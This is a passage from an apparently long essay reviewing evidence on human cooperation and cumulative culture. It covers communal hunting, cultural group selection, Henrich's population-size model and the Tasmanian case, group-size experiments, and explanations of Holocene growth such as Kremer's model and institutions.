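Eyewitness counts such as the one from 1771 are more reliable than estimates that depend on assumptions about building time. For 43 corrals in Nevada, where hunters trapped antelope-like pronghorns, one method gives an average of 143 builders, but it assumes that people built each corral in a single 12-hour day. If they took ten days, about 14 people would have been enough.

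People in a group of a few hundred may also know one another. Glowacki and Lew-Levy report that a Hadza man in Tanzania can expect to talk with more than 400 other men over his lifetime. A caribou hunter may therefore have known, or known of, many of the people at the driveline. There is strong evidence that foragers cooperated in groups much larger than a band, but weaker evidence that they did so with people they knew nothing about.

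Most of these cases date from the last 12,000 years, long after human psychology had largely taken shape. Boyd and Richerson also point to much older mass kills, including bison at Gran Dolina in Spain about 400,000 years ago and reindeer that Neanderthals killed in Germany about 54,000 years ago. Archaeologists can tell from bones that many animals died at once, but they can learn little from them about how many hunters took part or what kept them from shirking. The evidence is thinnest in Africa, where modern humans evolved. Two Kenyan sites are consistent with communal hunting, but there are other possible explanations. Nobody has observed large communal hunts or wars among the Hadza or the Ju/'hoansi, two of the most studied African forager peoples. Net hunts in the Congo Basin involve up to about 60 people, all from one band.

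Boyd and Richerson reply that 20th-century foragers are a poor guide to the past. Rifles had made it easier to hunt alone, states had suppressed wars, and herders had taken over the moist grasslands where large herds once roamed. This warning is fair, but it also makes modern foragers less useful as evidence for large-scale cooperation. Boyd and Richerson acknowledge that they looked for cases where they expected to find them, as fossil hunters do. Their cases refute the claim that mobile foragers could not cooperate in the hundreds, but they cannot show how common such cooperation was. That matters because natural selection would have adapted human psychology to large groups only if people's survival often depended on such groups. In cold climates it probably did, since families relied on the autumn hunts for winter food and clothing.

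### Where cooperative norms came from

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich explain the spread of cooperative norms by cultural group selection, which requires groups to become different and stay different. Migration steadily erodes genetic differences between groups, but cultural differences can last because migrants often adopt local customs. They copy the majority or the most admired people, and the group punishes those who break its rules. Groups whose norms help them cooperate then grow faster, win more wars, attract more migrants or inspire more imitators. Competition between groups is essential to the theory because people can punish one another for anything, including wearing the wrong clothes, so punishment alone preserves useless and harmful norms as readily as helpful ones.

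*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) illustrates this with cattle theft. If one population's norm forbids stealing from anyone who follows the same norm, while another's forbids stealing only from relatives, the first population loses less to theft and should gradually outgrow the second. A member of the second population can't get this benefit by adopting the better norm alone, because the neighbors would keep stealing. To benefit, that person has to move to the first population, or most of the second population has to adopt the better norm together.

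If competition between such groups shaped norms, people should cooperate more readily with groups whose norms are similar to their own. Handley and Mathew tested this among four herding peoples in northern Kenya, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who compete for pasture and water and sometimes raid one another's cattle. They asked 759 people about 49 norms, and used 16 short stories to ask whether someone should help, or refrain from harming, a person from another group. For each pair of groups, they calculated what share of the variation in norms lay between the groups rather than within them. This share was at most 0.058 for clans or territorial sections of the same people, and between 0.087 and 0.215 for different peoples. By comparison, the largest share of genetic variation between groups in a study of 27 neighboring peoples in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was 0.002.

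Cultural difference predicted cooperation well. An increase in cultural difference from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the chance that someone would endorse helping. Differences in norms about raiding had the strongest effect, as one would expect if war drove the competition. But cultural difference and geographic distance had a correlation of 0.93, which makes their effects hard to separate. Handley and Mathew answer that differences in raiding norms, the best predictor, had a correlation of only 0.63 with distance.

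Handley and Mathew's results fit cultural group selection but do not show it happening. They used stories to measure what people approved of, and herders who endorse sparing a stranger's cattle may still take them. The cause could also run the other way, since peoples who get along may mix more and so come to share norms. The Rendille were an exception, since they endorsed cooperation with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and depend on good relations with the stronger Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have worked out these norms by deliberation.

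Powers and colleagues think that rule-making of this kind, whether by bargaining or by trial and error, kept cooperation worthwhile for self-interested people as societies grew. They argue that adults often refuse to conform when it would cost them money. They also argue that most formal models have failed to show that copying the majority favors cooperation, although copying prestigious people does somewhat better. Smith similarly concludes that people judge and reshape their groups' norms for their own ends. Because people's fortunes often depend on their group's, especially in war, the rules they choose often benefit the group too.

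The two sides disagree less than they may appear to. Cultural group selection does not require people to act against their own interests. Turkana warriors who show cowardice on a raid risk a beating and a fine from men of their own age, so an entirely selfish warrior might fight bravely. Powers and colleagues accept that competition could spread good rules after people have bargained their way to them. They reject only versions of the theory in which people keep making real sacrifices for strangers, or keep taking on the burden of punishing others with nothing in return. To settle this, they propose that field researchers check whether people who monitor and punish others gain more than they lose by doing so. If they do, self-interest may be enough to explain enforcement, but if they consistently lose, they must have some other motive.

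Bargaining explains bad institutions more easily than group competition does. Powerful people can shape the rules in their favor, as the rulers of ancient Egypt did, and everyone else may have to accept them. Competition between groups might eventually remove such rules, but only if they made the group weaker. A despot who can tax and conscript a large population may defeat a neighbor with fairer rules, and the despot's institutions would then spread.

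## Models and experiments on how groups accumulate knowledge

Norms and institutions help explain how several hundred people could work a caribou driveline together, but not how anyone knew how to build one. Nearly everyone who uses such a technique learned it from someone else. Henrich and Muthukrishna call a population whose members learn from one another, and so produce inventions together, a "collective brain". *What Makes Us Smart?* supports the idea by noting how often several people have made the same invention independently, as with calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection. Apparently the ideas needed for each invention were already circulating, and more than one person combined them.

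### Henrich's model of skill and population size

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, expressed part of this idea as an equation. Suppose that *N* people make fishing nets, some better than others, and that every learner in the next generation tries to copy the best netmaker. Most do worse than that person, because they misjudge a knot or forget a step. A few do better, through luck or a successful experiment, and the following generation copies the best of them. Two numbers describe how the copies turn out: α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how widely the copies vary. In each generation,

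change in average skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln *N*),

where ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*.

The equation combines a gain and a loss. The gain comes from choosing whom to copy, since the best of *N* netmakers is better than the average one by about β × ln *N*. The loss comes from copying badly. It averages α − 0.577β, a little less than α, because a few lucky successes pull the average up. (The 0.577 is a constant that comes from the curve Henrich assumes for skill, which resembles a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side.) Skill grows only if the gain exceeds the loss, which requires a population larger than

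*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

If α is 7 and β is 1, the critical population is about 616. With 1,000 netmakers, average skill rises by 0.48 per generation, and with 300 it falls by 0.72. For an easier skill, with an α of 5, the critical population is about 83. A population that shrinks from 1,000 to 300 would therefore get steadily worse at making nets while still improving at the easier skill.

Learners in this model only need to get close enough to the best netmaker to watch. They do not have to share a goal or make sacrifices for one another, so the model supports the importance of contact and tolerance more than that of shared intentionality.

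Henrich's model also leaves a large role for individual ability. If learners improve slightly, so that α falls from 8 to 7, the critical population falls from about 1,674 to 616. If learners were much worse, with an α of 15, it would take a population of about 1.8 million to sustain the same skill. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities. This is reasonable when comparing human societies, but it means the model cannot show that population size, rather than intelligence, separates humans from apes.

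### Tool loss in Tasmania

Henrich designed the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools, the simplest technology of any people known at the time. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers.

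The archaeological record suggests that the Tasmanians once had more. Seven thousand years ago, the Rocky Cape site had three stone tools for every bone tool. By 4,000 years ago it had fifteen, and by about 3,500 years ago bone tools had disappeared. Fish bones vanished from Tasmanian sites at around the same time, and Tasmanians later refused the fish that Europeans offered them, with evident disgust. Stone tools, meanwhile, became somewhat finer. This fits the model, which predicts that when a population shrinks, hard skills decline while easier ones still improve. Henrich estimates that the island's 4,000 people included about 800 effective learners of any one craft, after leaving out children, older people and the sex that did not practice it. In the model, 800 learners can sustain a skill only if α is less than about 7.3 times β.

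Other archaeologists have argued that fishing and warm clothing were not worthwhile in Tasmania's climate. Henrich points in response to the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in similar conditions 10 degrees farther south. They had bows, fishing nets, sewn capes and bark canoes, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with peoples to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland and tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging peoples.

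A skill could also have disappeared by chance, if the few people who had it died without teaching it. But somebody should then have reinvented it within the next few thousand years. In Henrich's model, a reinvention might not last because the next generation would copy it badly and lose it again.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute nearly all of this. They argue that bone points are the only artifact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that bone points are easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Long after giving them up, Tasmanians still made waterproof shelters, woven baskets and bark canoes, which are all harder to make. If isolation removes the hardest skills first, the Tasmanians should have lost these skills before they stopped making bone points.

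Tasmania is a famous illustration of the model but weak evidence for it. Vaesen and colleagues call the Tasmanians' canoes seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women had to swim beside and pull. Henrich also suggests that people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, which would mean the Tasmanians lost a more difficult craft than making bone points. That is plausible, but it rests on wear marks and comparisons with Australia. The fish bones are uncertain too, because one archaeologist thinks they came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that it would be just as puzzling if the Tasmanians had never fished. It would be, but it would not be an example of a population losing a skill.

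### Whether larger populations have better tools

Vaesen and colleagues also criticize the model's assumption that everyone copies the best person. Many field studies report that children in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. If people copy only their parents or only the majority, a larger population does not reliably produce more skill. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied the same year, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that the original model had already allowed for parents. If learners copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in skill is

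*p* × [−α + β × (0.577 + ln *N*)].

Skill changes more slowly, but the critical population stays the same unless *p* is zero, which is unlikely. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa who say they learned most skills from a parent, boys and young men also learn from great elephant hunters. This answers the objection about parents fairly well, but it does not show how often people in the distant past could identify the best person and get close enough to learn.

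The comparisons between societies are harder to interpret. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested both population size and another possible influence on the complexity of a people's technology. Only two found that population size mattered. Four found a link only with environmental risk, such as the danger that a food source will fail. But Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that among 40 farming and herding peoples, larger populations had more tools and more complex ones, even after allowing for risk.

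Henrich and colleagues object that several of the negative studies reuse much the same data and measure the wrong thing. The model's *N* is the number of people who share knowledge, not the number an ethnographer counted in one group. Some of the studies treated nine Shoshone groups as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried and met for rituals. The counts are also doubtful. The source behind most of the negative results agreed with another survey on only one of 15 peoples in California. It listed 360 North Foothills Yokuts, while the other survey listed 3,900.

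With errors this large, studies could easily miss a real effect of population size. However, a theory about the number of people who share knowledge is hard to refute if researchers can explain away every failure by saying that groups were in contact. Until researchers measure contact directly, census figures are a poor test of Henrich's model, whether or not the results support it.

American patents are a more direct measure of invention. *What Makes Us Smart?* reports that between 1880 and 1940, more populous counties produced more patents per person. People with the same surname also patented more if they lived in a county with a wider variety of surnames, which the researchers used as a sign of varied backgrounds. Inventive people may have chosen to move to these counties, so the researchers also looked at immigration that depended on accidents such as the route of a railroad.

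### Experiments on group size

In laboratory experiments, researchers can set how many people share knowledge. *United We Improve* (Yong, 2013) describes two experiments by independent teams that found an advantage for larger groups.

The first, by Maxime Derex and colleagues, involved 366 male college students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. Everyone saw how to make two virtual tools, a simple arrowhead and a fishing net that was harder to make but earned more. Over 15 rounds, players could see how well others in their group had done and choose whom to copy. The small groups were much more likely to lose the ability to make the net and fall back on the arrowhead, much as the model suggests Tasmanians might have done.

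Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalyzed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. Such disputes can arise because group size affects scores even when nobody copies anyone. The best of 16 people will usually beat the best of two, so a group's top score alone doesn't show that its members learned from one another.

Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had participants recreate an image with unfamiliar editing software and then leave instructions for the next "generation." Some participants got instructions from one predecessor and others from five. After ten generations, everyone who had learned from five predecessors was more skilled than anyone who had learned from one. In a second task, which began with expert instruction in tying knots, skill declined in both groups, but less among those who learned from five.

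Having more people to copy does not always help. Nicolas Fay and colleagues had 543 people make paper planes after seeing planes made by one, two or four predecessors. The planes flew farther over the generations only when participants saw the work of a single predecessor. Those who saw more predecessors' work had better planes available to copy, but may have had too much to keep track of. *Reply to Martens* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) accepts that larger populations might have done better if participants had known who was prestigious, but says that more evidence is needed. A larger population therefore helps only if learners can tell whom to copy and can take in what they see. Henrich's equation assumes that learners can tell whom to copy, and includes their ability to take in what they see only through α and β.

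### Too much contact

Even when people copy the right person, they can all copy the same one. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, had groups of six invent a virtual medicine over 72 trials. Players combined ingredients three at a time, and certain combinations unlocked a new ingredient that made better medicines possible. To make the best medicines, a group had to go three steps along each of two separate lines of discovery and then combine the results.

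In fully connected groups, every player could see what all the others had made. Partly connected groups consisted of three pairs, whose members saw only each other's work except when someone occasionally visited another pair. None of the fully connected groups completed both lines, but 58.3 percent of the partly connected groups did, and all of those went on to combine them. The fully connected groups did better at first. But players usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so everyone was soon following the same line. Switching to the other line then meant accepting a lower score.

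*What Makes Us Smart?* gives the electric car as a historical parallel. More than a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric. After the Model T arrived in 1908 with a lower price and a longer range, manufacturers largely gave up on electric cars for a century.

Copying in the medicine game was easy, so the pairs ran almost no risk of forgetting what they had learned. Small, isolated groups in the real world do lose skills, as Henrich's model predicts. Derex and Boyd therefore expect an intermediate amount of contact to work best, enough to preserve skills but not so much that everyone thinks alike. The best amount presumably depends on how hard the skill is to copy and how many approaches are worth exploring.

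### Reasoning or inheritance

Steven Pinker, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides give individual reasoning a larger role. They argue that humans live in a "cognitive niche," surviving by working out cause and effect. A person can think of a way to remove a plant's poison or trap a fast antelope within a lifetime, while the plant or antelope would need many generations to evolve a new defense. In their account, language and cooperation evolved alongside this ability, partly because people can share know-how without losing it. They accept that people learn most of what they know from others, but hold that somebody had to figure it out first.

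Boyd, Richerson and Henrich reply that humans live in a "cultural niche," because surviving in most places takes more knowledge than any individual could work out. Their best-known evidence is the fate of explorers who lacked that knowledge. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern, but did not fully follow the method the Yandruwandha used to prepare it as food. Badly prepared nardoo destroys vitamin B1, and both men weakened and died despite having plenty of nardoo to eat. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

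In 1846 the ships of John Franklin's naval expedition became trapped in the ice near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the Netsilik Inuit hunted seals through the winter. All 129 men died. Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the same island, learned from the Netsilik how to dress and travel, and came home safely.

These cases show how helpless newcomers can be, but not how the Yandruwandha and the Netsilik acquired their knowledge. The explorers were hungry and often ill, and they had only months or a few years to learn, whereas local people had many generations. Franklin's crew may also have been too large for the island's game to feed. An ancestor of the Yandruwandha may have worked out how to make nardoo safe and taught everyone else, as Pinker would expect, or people may have copied whichever cooks stayed healthy without knowing what kept them healthy.

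To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to watch a technique improve and check whether the people improving it understand it. Derex and colleagues did this by asking participants to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes with a sliding weight on each, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. A wheel gathers speed more easily if the weights are close to the axle, and an uneven arrangement can give it an extra push at the start (Derex 2022, *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*).

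Participants worked one after another, and each saw the last arrangements the previous person had tried. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the people at the end understood the physics no better than those at the beginning. In another version, participants could also pass on written theories. This did not make the wheels faster, and many people who inherited a theory about one of the two effects ignored the other.

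The experiment shows that a technique can improve without anyone understanding why it works. But the participants started with a wheel, which someone else had invented, and could make it faster just by moving a weight.

### Where insight may be indispensable

Derex thinks the term "cumulative culture" covers two processes. In what he calls Type I, people improve something without changing which natural phenomena it uses. In Type II, they start using an additional phenomenon.

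The wheel experiment and the violin are both examples of Type I. Over several centuries, the sound holes of the violin and its ancestors changed from circles to the familiar f-shapes, which made them about twice as good at carrying sound from the air inside. The change was slow enough to have come from copying errors, if people kept the instruments that sounded more powerful. Homing pigeons can do something similar. When researchers flew pigeons in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a newcomer, the changing pairs developed more direct routes than pairs that stayed together. This improvement is limited because a route cannot get any better once it is straight.

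Type II removes such limits. Chimpanzees sharpen sticks for hunting by biting them, which leaves the fibers crushed and damp, so even a skilled biter can't make a really sharp spear. A stone flake cuts the fibers cleanly, and fire can then harden the point. Progress of this kind does not always take insight, because ordinary trial and error may be enough if each step brings an immediate reward. A chimpanzee that cracks nuts with a stone sometimes breaks off a sharp flake by accident, and people who kept fires for other reasons would have noticed what heat did to food, wood and stone.

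A bow is different because the energy stored in bent wood is no help to a hunter who has not yet made a string and arrows. Derex argues that somebody had to see a use for the stored energy and work toward it before getting any reward, which requires causal reasoning and planning for a distant goal. Learners need some of the same abilities, because many steps in making a bow have no obvious benefit until the bow is finished.

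This argument is based on what a bow requires, not on an experiment, and it holds only if there was no useful halfway stage. There may have been one, since Derex suggests that hunting bows might have followed bow drills, which people spun with a bowstring. But someone would still have had to turn the drill into something that could shoot.

A large population does not guarantee discoveries like this. Derex notes that people in Australia never developed bows, spring traps or string instruments, all of which depend on stored elastic energy, even though the mainland had a much larger population than Tasmania. If a brilliant Tasmanian had invented the bow, it might still have been lost because too few people could copy it well. Insight may therefore be necessary to start some technologies, and a large population to keep and improve them. So Pinker, Tooby and Cosmides have a good case about how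 the bow originated, and Boyd, Richerson and Henrich have a good case about how most archers came to have it without inventing it themselves.

As technologies multiply, learners also need more time to catch up. In one computer game, players had to make axes, cut down trees, and build totem poles from the logs. Those who inherited more discoveries spent longer recreating them and had less time to add anything new. One solution is for people to specialize and work together. The average Hollywood film crew grew from about eight people in the 1910s to about 604 in the 2000s, and the number of different jobs on a film rose from about seven to 283. Hundreds of specialists can make a film only if norms and institutions let them rely on one another.

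## The growth of human power since the last ice age with unchanged brains

In the roughly 12,000 years since the last ice age ended (the Holocene), the human population, its energy use and its output have all grown enormously. Human brains did not improve in that time. Some writers therefore argue that intelligence cannot be the source of human power and that something else must have driven the growth. Supporters of the cooperative account usually say it was institutions.

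### How much numbers, energy use and output grew

The world had about 4 million people 12,000 years ago, according to Our World in Data's *The world population has increased rapidly in recent centuries* (2023). It had about 1 billion around 1800 and now has about 8 billion, 2,000 times the starting figure. The population doubled eight times in the nearly 12,000 years before 1800 and has doubled three more times since, in little more than two centuries.

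The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, calculates that the human population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 percent from then until 1600. In the 1960s it grew by about 2 percent a year. A population would take about 95,000 years to double at the first rate, 1,900 at the second, 950 at the third and 34 at the last.

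Energy use rose even more steeply. People have used around 22 zettajoules since about 1950 (a zettajoule is a billion trillion joules), compared with 14.6 in all of the Holocene before then. Their average rate of energy use since 1950 has been about 250 times the earlier average.

Output is harder to measure. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) identifies only two serious attempts to estimate long-run world economic growth. One of them, by the economist Bradford De Long, starts from population estimates, so early output figures derived this way are not independent evidence of growth. But even if output per person had stayed constant, total output would have grown 2,000-fold along with population, and the average person now produces far more than a forager did.

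The population figures are rough too, and several data sets rely on the same atlas for early dates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But the conclusion does not require precise figures, because even if 40 million people were alive 12,000 years ago, the population has still grown 200-fold.

### Whether brains stayed the same

Human brains could have changed in size or in ability, and the evidence on size comes from skulls. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) analyzed 985 skulls of humans, their ancestors and fossil apes. They concluded that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago (with a margin of error spanning 1,000 to 5,000 years ago), 50 times faster than they had once grown. They attribute this to people storing knowledge outside their heads and making decisions in groups, so that each person needed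 less brain. They compare this with ants, whose colonies manage complicated tasks with very small brains. If they are right, human power grew while brains got smaller, and collective knowledge helped cause both.

Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, object that only 23 of the skulls date from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, while 578 fall into the most recent 100-year interval. The 23 come from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, where complex societies arose at different times. When Villmoare and Grabowski kept only modern humans and averaged the skulls within each century, so that the recent ones no longer dominated, the shrinkage disappeared. They conclude that brain size has been stable for 300,000 years.

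DeSilva and colleagues replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that such averaging gives one odd skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds of skulls from a well-sampled century. In their revised data, 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before the Holocene have an average braincase volume of 1,458 cubic centimeters, compared with about 1,345 in large surveys of recent people. Smaller bodies explain only part of the difference, about 22 cubic centimeters by one earlier estimate.

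The reply makes a good case that brains are smaller now than in the ice age, because that comparison does not depend on the few skulls from the period in between. The claims that the shrinkage dates to 3,000 years ago and that complex societies caused it both rely on those skulls.

Brain size is a poor guide to ability. *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered* (2026) estimates that the anatomical differences between the brains of Neanderthals and modern humans living at the same time predict a cognitive difference of at most 0.14 standard deviations, well within the range among living human populations.

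In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They found 479 places in the genome where natural selection had steadily made one variant more or less common. They calculated polygenic scores, which add up many variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait in people today. The average score for intelligence test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations in 10,000 years, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. Scores for household income and years of schooling also rose, but the score for brain volume showed no significant trend.

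So brains may have improved, at least in one part of the world. But the 0.74 figure describes a polygenic score, which captures only some of the differences between people, and not their abilities. If the score accounted for a tenth of the variation in test results, for example, the rise would predict an improvement of about 0.23 standard deviations, or three to four IQ points. Selection may also have favored variants that the score misses.

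Akbari and colleagues are cautious about what selection was favoring. For most of the period nobody took intelligence tests, went to school or had a household income, and researchers have measured the effects of these variants only in industrial societies. Many of the variants are also associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on how the body handles food. In Iceland over the past century, selection lowered the genetic score for schooling.

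A trend in West Eurasia also does not show that the same trend occurred elsewhere. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) point out in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* that most such studies have covered only Europe. They looked for selection in 7,244 ancient and living people from five regions and found 31 clear signals.

The timing of the growth is the best reason to doubt that better brains drove it. The selection that Akbari and colleagues detected had mostly faded by 2,000 years ago, but the population has grown from 1 billion to 8 billion since 1800, in about eight generations. The argument from unchanged brains is therefore stronger for the industrial period than for the beginnings of farming, when genetic change might have contributed something.

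### A climate that allowed farming

A better climate, rather than better brains, may have started the growth in human power. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, argue that nobody could have farmed during the last ice age. The air was dry and low in carbon dioxide, which plants need. Greenland ice also shows abrupt warm and cold spells that lasted only a decade or two. Off California, the sea temperature swung by about 8°C, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. People could not have developed a way of life based on a few crops before the weather changed again.

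The climate settled about 11,600 years ago, and people in some regions began to rely on plants almost immediately. *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene* (Richerson and Boyd, 2001) counts at least seven independent origins of farming, none before then. After living without farming for so long, people on separate continents are unlikely to have all thought of it within the same few thousand years by coincidence.

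Researchers disagree about which feature of the climate mattered. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* emphasizes seasonality instead of stability, and also tries to explain why people took up farming even though it left them with less to consume. A stable climate cannot explain why growth kept speeding up, because the climate stayed fairly stable throughout the Holocene. Nor can climate alone explain why humans started farming, since chimpanzees lived through the same period and did not.

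Richerson and his co-authors attribute what happened next to competition between groups, as in cultural group selection. Communities that got more food from their land, or organized themselves better, displaced their neighbors or were copied by them. Any one group could therefore choose not to adopt farming and complex institutions, but in the long run nearly everyone had to.

### More people and more ideas

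Kremer's explanation for the acceleration is that a larger population has more inventors. His model starts with

*Y* = *A* × *p*^α,

where *Y* is total output, *A* is the level of technology and *p* is population. Because α is below 1 and the amount of land is fixed, each extra person adds less output than the one before. Following the economist Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows until income per person falls to the level at which people just replace themselves. Better technology therefore produces more people, not richer ones. He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology then grows at a rate of *g* × *p*, where *g* is inventiveness per person, and so

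growth rate of population = *g* × *p* / (1 − α).

A population twice as large should grow twice as fast. In Kremer's data, which run from a million years ago to 1990, each additional billion people goes with about 0.52 percentage points more growth per year. This rule predicts growth of 0.47 percent a year in 1800, when the actual rate was 0.58 percent. The rule fails for recent decades. It predicts 2.3 percent a year for the 1980s, when the actual rate was 1.8 percent. Kremer attributes the slowdown to rising incomes, since richer people tend to have fewer children.

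Many things have grown along with population, so a good fit does not prove that population was the cause. Kremer therefore compares separate populations. Rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another when the ice melted. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with the most land, and so the most people to begin with, should have advanced furthest by about 1500.

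| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², c. 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 |

Kremer ranks the regions' technology in the same order as their land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, Australia had hunter-gatherers with a wide range of tools, and Tasmania had the simple toolkit that Henrich's model is meant to explain. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. The four regions that remained inhabited would fall in this order by chance 1 time in 24.

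That is suggestive, but there are very few regions to compare, and Tasmania may have been more densely populated than Australia. Large regions also had other advantages. Richerson and Boyd cite the geographer Jared Diamond's argument that Eurasia runs east to west, so crops could spread far while staying in a suitable climate. The Near East was also unusually rich in large-seeded grasses, while California, with a similar climate, had none by the same standard.

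Kremer's model resembles the collective brain applied to the whole world, but it also allows for the effects of institutions. Kremer points out that Belgians did not invent most of the technology they use, but Belgium is rich because they have the education and social institutions to use it. Population may therefore explain why the world as a whole advanced faster and faster, while institutions explain much of the difference between countries at a given time.

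### Energy and knowledge

Fossil fuels made the growth of the past two centuries much larger. But coal was in the ground throughout the ice age and the Holocene. People needed pumps and engines before they could mine and burn it in large amounts, and they needed companies and markets to pay for the machines. Energy is therefore better described as one way that knowledge and organization increased human power than as a separate explanation. It may still have been indispensable, since a society with the same knowledge but no coal might have stopped growing much sooner. Richerson and Boyd leave open whether industrial societies have grown larger than they can sustain once these fuels run out.

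Accumulated knowledge is a stronger alternative to institutions as an explanation for the growth of human power, because each generation inherited more of it. The effects of knowledge and institutions are hard to separate over thousands of years, since states kept written records and trained specialists, and writing helped officials run states. To separate them, researchers need cases where people had similar knowledge but different institutions.

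### Evidence on institutions

Richerson and Boyd offer armies as one such case, citing estimates that 100 German soldiers in the Second World War were as effective as about 120 British or American soldiers, or 200 Soviet ones, after allowing for differences in numbers, supplies and air power. They credit German organization, in which recruits from the same region served together, men who trained together fought together, and officers stayed close to their troops. This supports their view that large institutions work best when they imitate the small groups in which people evolved. But the evidence comes from a single war, which the Allies won partly through better supplies, and those also took organization.

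In 2018 Peter Turchin and colleagues compared 414 societies from 30 regions using Seshat, a databank of coded information on past societies. Nine features, including population, territory, levels of government and writing, rose together so closely that a single scale accounted for about three quarters of the variation. In 2022 the team tested 17 possible causes of rising complexity. The best predictors were productive farming and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry.

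These results fit the idea that competition between groups spread more complex institutions. They are weaker evidence that institutions increased human power, because the complexity scale combines measures of population and government. Coding the data also takes a lot of judgment. In 2021 members of the project retracted a paper on religion after critics showed that it had treated missing evidence as evidence of absence.

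The division of Korea comes closer to an experiment. Koreans had shared a state, a language and a common ancestry for centuries when the United States and the Soviet Union divided the country in 1945. The North, which had more of the heavy industry, adopted central planning, while the South kept private property and markets. By 2000, according to the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, income per person was about $16,100 in the South and $1,000 in the North.

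Two generations are far too few for genetic change to explain a sixteenfold gap, and both halves of Korea began with much the same knowledge. The figure for the North is partly guesswork, and the two countries had different allies and different access to foreign trade, but these are unlikely to account for the whole difference. North Korea organizes mass labor and maintains one of the world's largest armies, so the comparison does not show that South Koreans cooperated more. The two governments directed cooperation toward different ends and rewarded people differently for taking part.

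### What an unchanging cause can explain

Even if brains stayed exactly the same throughout the Holocene, intelligence could still be essential to human power. Oxygen does not explain why a house burned down on Tuesday and not on Monday, because it was there on both days. But the house could not have burned without it, and oxygen helps explain why houses can burn on Earth and not on the Moon. In the same way, an unchanging brain cannot explain why humans were more powerful in 1900 than in 10,000 BC, but it may explain why humans built cities and chimpanzees did not.

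*Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* notes that technology advanced very slowly for tens of thousands of years after people had modern brains, even on the latest proposed date for those brains. So intelligence was not enough by itself. Neither was shared intentionality, which is older still by Tomasello's dates. If intelligence is ruled out as the source of human power because it did not change, so are shared intentionality and a tolerant temperament. By that standard, only things that did change, such as institutions, knowledge and population, could be the source.

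The test is also too strict, because something constant can produce growth if its effects accumulate. In Kremer's model, inventiveness per person never changes, yet population grows faster and faster because each invention supports more inventors. The level of inventiveness can also matter a great deal. Time and inventiveness enter the model's solution only as a product, so people who were half as inventive would take twice as long to reach any given population. Twelve thousand years after the ice age, they would have reached only the population that real humans had after 6,000. By Kremer's figures, the world would now have about 7 million people instead of 8 billion.

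That calculation depends on taking a very simple model literally, but it shows how two species could have ended up far apart under the same climate without either one's abilities changing. It does not show which abilities mattered. The *g* in Kremer's equation covers everything that affects how many useful inventions a person contributes to the shared stock, including how well people reason, how freely they share what they know and whether their institutions reward them for it. We cannot separate these factors using human history alone, because every society in it consisted of people who could both reason and cooperate far better than a chimpanzee.

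## Measuring how much human groups outperform individuals

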